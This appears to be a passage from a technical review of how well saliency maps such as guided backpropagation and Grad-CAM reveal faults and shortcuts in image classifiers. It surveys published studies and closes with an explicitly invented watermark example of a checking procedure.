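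Stadelmann and colleagues did not find the problems they describe in the catheter project through maps. One problem was that an operator who sees a defect on a rotating balloon may mark it only in the first photograph, which makes sense to a person but gives the network contradictory examples. Another was the common practice of rotating training images by 90 degrees to get more of them. Scratches along the balloon are more dangerous than scratches across it, and rotation turns one kind into the other. The researchers say such knowledge comes only from working closely with product experts.

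Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a version of VGG-16 to tell which way up a photograph should be. The newest works they cite date from 2016, so the research may be older than the paper. On a standard collection of scenes, the network was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the best earlier method. On their own photographs from Flickr, it was right 92.5% of the time. They used guided maps to explain individual answers. In a correctly oriented indoor photograph, the map emphasised the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that the network classified as upright, the map emphasised a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture.

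Joshi and Guerzhoy call these interpretations "necessarily speculative". They had some evidence that the network used objects, since it worked best when training started from weights already trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, but this doesn't show whether it used this particular glass. They could have tested the idea by covering the glass and checking whether the answer changed. Another map would have helped less, because guided maps change so little between classes that the map for the correct orientation would probably have shown the glass too.

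For the most thorough check in this group, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, trained networks to locate an extra electrical pathway in the heart from an electrocardiogram. The classes were 24 regions of the heart, and the data were 8,842 simulated recordings from a computer model of one person's heart. The network they chose to explain treats each recording as an image, with 200 time points along one side and the 12 leads (the standard views of the heart's electrical activity) along the other. It was right 95.03% of the time.

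Ragonesi and colleagues made guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps. Their network has no pooling between its convolutional layers and a stride of 1, so its Grad-CAM maps are as detailed as its input, unlike the coarse maps from VGG. The expert who had generated the recordings inspected the maps and found that they emphasised the parts of the heartbeat that the condition is known to alter. Ragonesi and colleagues then calculated each lead's share of the total Guided Grad-CAM values. Lead V2 had the largest share, which agreed with an earlier study that had directly measured how much each lead changed when the pathway moved.

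That earlier study used the same simulated recordings, so anything peculiar to that one heart would affect both results. Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that V2's importance may partly reflect the position of this person's heart and the electrodes. They analysed maps only for recordings the network had classified correctly. For the 44 errors in the test set, they instead plotted the true locations of the pathways and found that most lay close to the border between two regions.

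In *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bakken, Kvam and colleagues started from errors. They ran VGG-16 on a handful of new photographs of English springer spaniels and noticed that all the misclassified dogs were in water. Their method takes the last convolutional layer's activations for a small batch of images, finds the three combinations of feature maps that vary most across the batch, and displays them as red, green and blue. They put each misclassified spaniel in a batch with three correctly classified spaniels and three images of the class the network had wrongly predicted.

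One spaniel that the network misclassified as a goose had a red head, like the other spaniels, but a green body, as was typical of the geese. Bakken and colleagues concluded that the water most likely caused the errors by hiding parts of the dogs' bodies. They checked that an untrained network gave completely different colours, but the colours are not directly connected to the class scores, and the network could also have associated the water itself with geese. Hiding the legs of a spaniel on dry land would distinguish between the two explanations, but the researchers did not edit the photographs or retrain the network.

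### Four planted faults

Researchers can learn more from a fault they planted themselves, because they know what the pictures should show. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) compared 15 explanation methods in debugging tests on the four kinds of fault in the table below. The scores are structural similarity (SSIM) values, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | Result for guided backpropagation |
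|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | The maps emphasised the background, scoring 0.58 or 0.82 depending on the ideal map used |
| Mislabelled data | They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Maps of an image looked alike whether its training label was right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99 across all methods) |
| Corrupted weights | They replaced VGG-16's weights with random ones, starting from the output | The maps did not reveal random weights in the upper layers |
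| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | The maps resembled those from a network trained on clothing (0.80 to 0.82) |

The spurious correlation was the only fault that the maps seemed to reveal. The network had certainly learned it, since it correctly identified 97% of background images without an animal as "sky" or "bamboo". But the maps' scores depend heavily on which ideal map they are compared with. The first ideal put all the emphasis on the background. The second weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies among noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 against the first ideal, almost the lowest of all the methods, and 0.98 against the second, the highest.

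The second ideal also favours methods that redraw their input. Such a method draws the same bamboo whether or not a dog stands in front of it, so it would score well even if the network ignored the bamboo. The scores came only from the faulty network, so they cannot rule out that a method scored well just by redrawing the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the classifier's answers and explanation maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, not guided backpropagation.

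The median ratings for the classifier without faults were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. For a classifier trained on mislabelled images they were 1, 2 and 1, but the participants mostly rejected it because its answers were wrong. They rejected the classifier with random upper layers and one that received unfamiliar breeds for the same reason.

The classifier with a spurious correlation was harder to judge, with medians of 2, 2 and 3 and a wide spread of opinions. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Most people can tell at least some dog breeds apart, so participants could probably judge some of the answers without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on maps more when they cannot do this.

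### A fault that the engineer does not know about

Everyone who judged the maps of birds and dogs in the 2020 similarity tests knew that the background was the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays (to estimate age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. For one class in each dataset, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images.

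They also measured whether a network relied on the added signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\,\text{answer for } x \text{ with the signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer for } x \neq j\,\big]$$

where $j$ is the affected class. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This test needs no explanation map, only a suspected signal and a way to add it to an image.

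They then compared maps from the faulty and normal networks. The table gives the SSIM scores for the hospital tag, in the order hand, knee and dogs.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
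| Faulty against normal network, both on the same tagged image | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on the same untagged image | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag more than the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients did, both when the network relied on the tag and when it ignored it. Guided backpropagation redraws edges, so it would show a tag made of sharp letters in either case. On the dog photographs, its maps scored 0.88 for the network that used the tag and 0.81 for the one that didn't.

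The figures give guided backpropagation some support. The difference between the first two rows is larger for guided backpropagation (0.20, 0.13 and 0.07) than for the gradient (0.09, 0.09 and −0.05), so an engineer with a normal network for comparison might learn more from the guided maps. Without that comparison, the engineer sees a single map with a bright tag and cannot tell which row it belongs to.

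The last row covers an engineer who has no tagged images to inspect. The guided maps of untagged images were fairly similar for the two networks, so they give little warning of the fault. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault, even when the researchers knew about it. A map can highlight a tag, but blur has no outline to highlight, and an engineer who sees emphasis on the background cannot tell that the network is responding to its sharpness.

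Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. Each participant saw either SmoothGrad maps, scores from a method called TCAV, a ranking of the most influential training images, or only the classifier's answers. TCAV estimates how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

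| Median recommendation for the faulty classifier (1 to 5) | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |

The only participants who rejected the faulty classifier were those who had been warned and shown TCAV scores. The maps made people less confident than the classifier's answers alone did, but their median rating of 3 was neither acceptance nor rejection. TCAV has an advantage in this comparison because people who saw its scores were given the name of the suspicious concept, while people who saw the maps had to notice it themselves.

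*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare different types of explanation methods on spurious signals unknown to the user, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. Both studies could be right if maps contain traces of a fault that a calculation can detect but people viewing them miss.

### Tests on medical images

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. One dataset had 10,675 images with outlines of pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. The other had 14,863 images with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers treated each pixel's brightness in a map as a prediction that the pixel was diseased, and measured the area under the precision-recall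 curve, which is high when the brightest pixels cover all the diseased tissue and little else.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best explanation method (XRAI, which ranks whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked areas in other patients, ignoring the image | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Guided backpropagation located pneumothorax no better than the average of the marked areas did, and it located pneumonia less well than that average. For pneumonia, its maps from a trained network located the disease no better than its maps from a random network.

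A map can fail this test and still be useful for debugging. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube. A map that correctly highlights the tube would score badly because much of the tube lies outside the diseased area. Arun and colleagues mention this limitation. Their test shows that a map cannot replace a network trained to locate disease, though some clinical researchers had used maps for that purpose.

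Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' weight randomisation test on both datasets, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test on the same kind of network, Inception v3. This is probably because Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising all the weights changed its map more than switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that redraws its input will produce similar maps for different patients, and even a moderate change from randomising the weights is enough to pass.

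They also trained the same network twice and compared the maps. On the pneumothorax images, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM had an average SSIM above 0.5. Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore produce quite different maps without either having a fault. In the last row of the hospital tag table, the gradient maps of the faulty and normal networks differed on untagged images, but an engineer could not assume that this difference was a sign of the fault.

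Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. Clinicians can evidently like a method whose maps match the disease poorly.

### Recent benchmarks and user studies

Some recent studies still measure whether people like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience looked at gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. They rated how much they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that they trusted the classification. A map that raised trust in a faulty classifier would score well on both questions.

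The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a better measure. The 1,150 participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers, some with explanations, and then predicted its answers for new images. One scenario used a biased classifier of wolves and huskies. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation, so a misleading map can leave an engineer with a worse understanding of the classifier as well as wasting time. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a study closer to debugging, in which 100 crowd workers judged written reports on classifiers that the researchers had trained with and without a gender bias.

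Recent benchmarks usually plant a shortcut, a spurious correlation that a network relies on. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point fell on it 96% of the time for the gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, Grad-CAM still pointed to the empty corner 92% of the time, and the gradient map did so 56% of the time.

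If this holds more widely, an engineer could use Grad-CAM to detect a shortcut that does not appear in the image under inspection. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study found that the methods it tested were little help in detecting such shortcuts, but it did not test Grad-CAM. However, the square always appeared in the same place, unlike most real shortcuts. The textbook also says that the tools work "only if you know to check".

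How clearly a map reveals a shortcut also depends on the shortcut's strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment with small photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles, where a planted patch made the network mistake ships for dogs. The method finds the training image that contributed most to a wrong answer, then maps the influential pixels in that image. The maps concentrated more on the patch when a larger share of the training images contained it. A weak shortcut can therefore cause some errors without standing out in a map.

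Other benchmarks include shortcuts that are not confined to one part of the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses pictures of clothing with a planted patch, a planted background or a colour cast over the whole image. A heatmap can highlight the patch, but it cannot show that the overall colour determined the answer.

Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found another reason why a single picture may miss a shortcut. He compared layers trained on clean and skewed data in several types of network and found that shortcuts were spread across layers. The early layers mostly encoded the spurious features, while the deeper ones mostly lost the features that would have worked on clean data. Guided backpropagation depends strongly on early layers, so it may show the spurious feature but is much less likely to show that the later layers have stopped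 using the right ones.

### A checking procedure, with an illustration

These results support using the maps to form hypotheses about faults and experiments to test them. The following example and its numbers are invented. A classifier sorts photographs of boats into ferries, yachts and canoes. Almost all the training photographs of ferries came from one agency, which prints its watermark in the lower right corner. The classifier recognises 97% of the ferries in the agency's other photographs, but only 71% of those in new photographs taken by an engineer.

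The engineer writes down the suspected fault, which is that the classifier relies on the watermark. If so, adding the watermark to photographs of yachts and canoes should change many of the answers to "ferry", and removing it from photographs of ferries should cause errors. Such suspicions can come from people who know how the data were collected, as in the catheter project, or from something the misclassified images have in common, such as water around the spaniels. A program can also propose them. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists possible biases, tests them on images and revises the list.

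**Compare the maps.** The engineer chooses a watermarked ferry, because maps reveal a visible signal best when the image contains it and the map explains the class that it predicts. The guided map for "ferry" shows the outline of the hull and a bright watermark. The engineer then makes three more pictures of the same photograph:

- The guided map for "yacht" shows the watermark just as brightly.
- The guided map from a copy of the network with random weights shows it too.
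- So does the output of an edge detector.

The bright watermark in the first map is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses it. The Grad-CAM maps are more helpful because the corner is bright for "ferry" and dark for "yacht". This difference justifies an experiment but does not confirm the fault.

**Edit the suspected feature.** Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough and that researchers should change the image and measure the response. They use two quantities for a region $S$ of an image:

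$$\text{Suff}(S) = f(\text{image with only } S \text{ kept}), \qquad \text{Necc}(S) = 1 - f(\text{image with } S \text{ removed})$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class. In one photograph, the watermark alone on a grey background gets a probability of 0.83 for "ferry", and the photograph without the watermark gets 0.35. The watermark's sufficiency is then 0.83 and its necessity 0.65. An image that is almost entirely grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the engineer gives more weight to natural-looking edits, such as filling in the watermark with the surrounding water.

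Each edit also needs a control. The engineer adds different text of the same size to the yacht and canoe photographs, and fills in an equally large patch in another corner of the ferry photographs. If these changes had as much effect as adding or removing the watermark, the classifier would be sensitive to text or to editing in general.

The engineer adds the watermark to half the photographs in every class, so that it no longer predicts the label, then retrains the network with the same settings and measures again. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes an alternative: training a network not to rely on image regions that someone has marked as irrelevant. This also requires the engineer to identify the shortcut first.

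| Test in the illustration | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Yachts and canoes called "ferry" after adding the watermark | 62% | 4% |
| Yachts and canoes called "ferry" after adding other text | 3% | 3% |
| Watermarked ferries recognised | 97% | 93% |
| The same ferries recognised with the watermark filled in | 68% | 92% |
| The same ferries recognised with another corner filled in | 96% | 92% |
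| Ferries recognised in the engineer's new photographs | 71% | 88% |

The original network's results confirm the suspected fault, and the retrained network's results show that the repair worked. Performance on the agency's own photographs fell from 97% to 93% because the watermark had helped the original network classify them, so an engineer who checked only those photographs would have rejected the repair.

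Training results vary by chance, so the engineer also retrains the network several times on the unchanged data. Those networks recognise between 70% and 73% of the ferries in the new photographs, so chance cannot explain the rise to 88%. The network that reached 88% still does five percentage points worse on the new photographs than on the agency's. The watermark no longer accounts for that difference, so the engineer needs to look for another cause, such as the weather or the angle from which the agency photographs its ferries.
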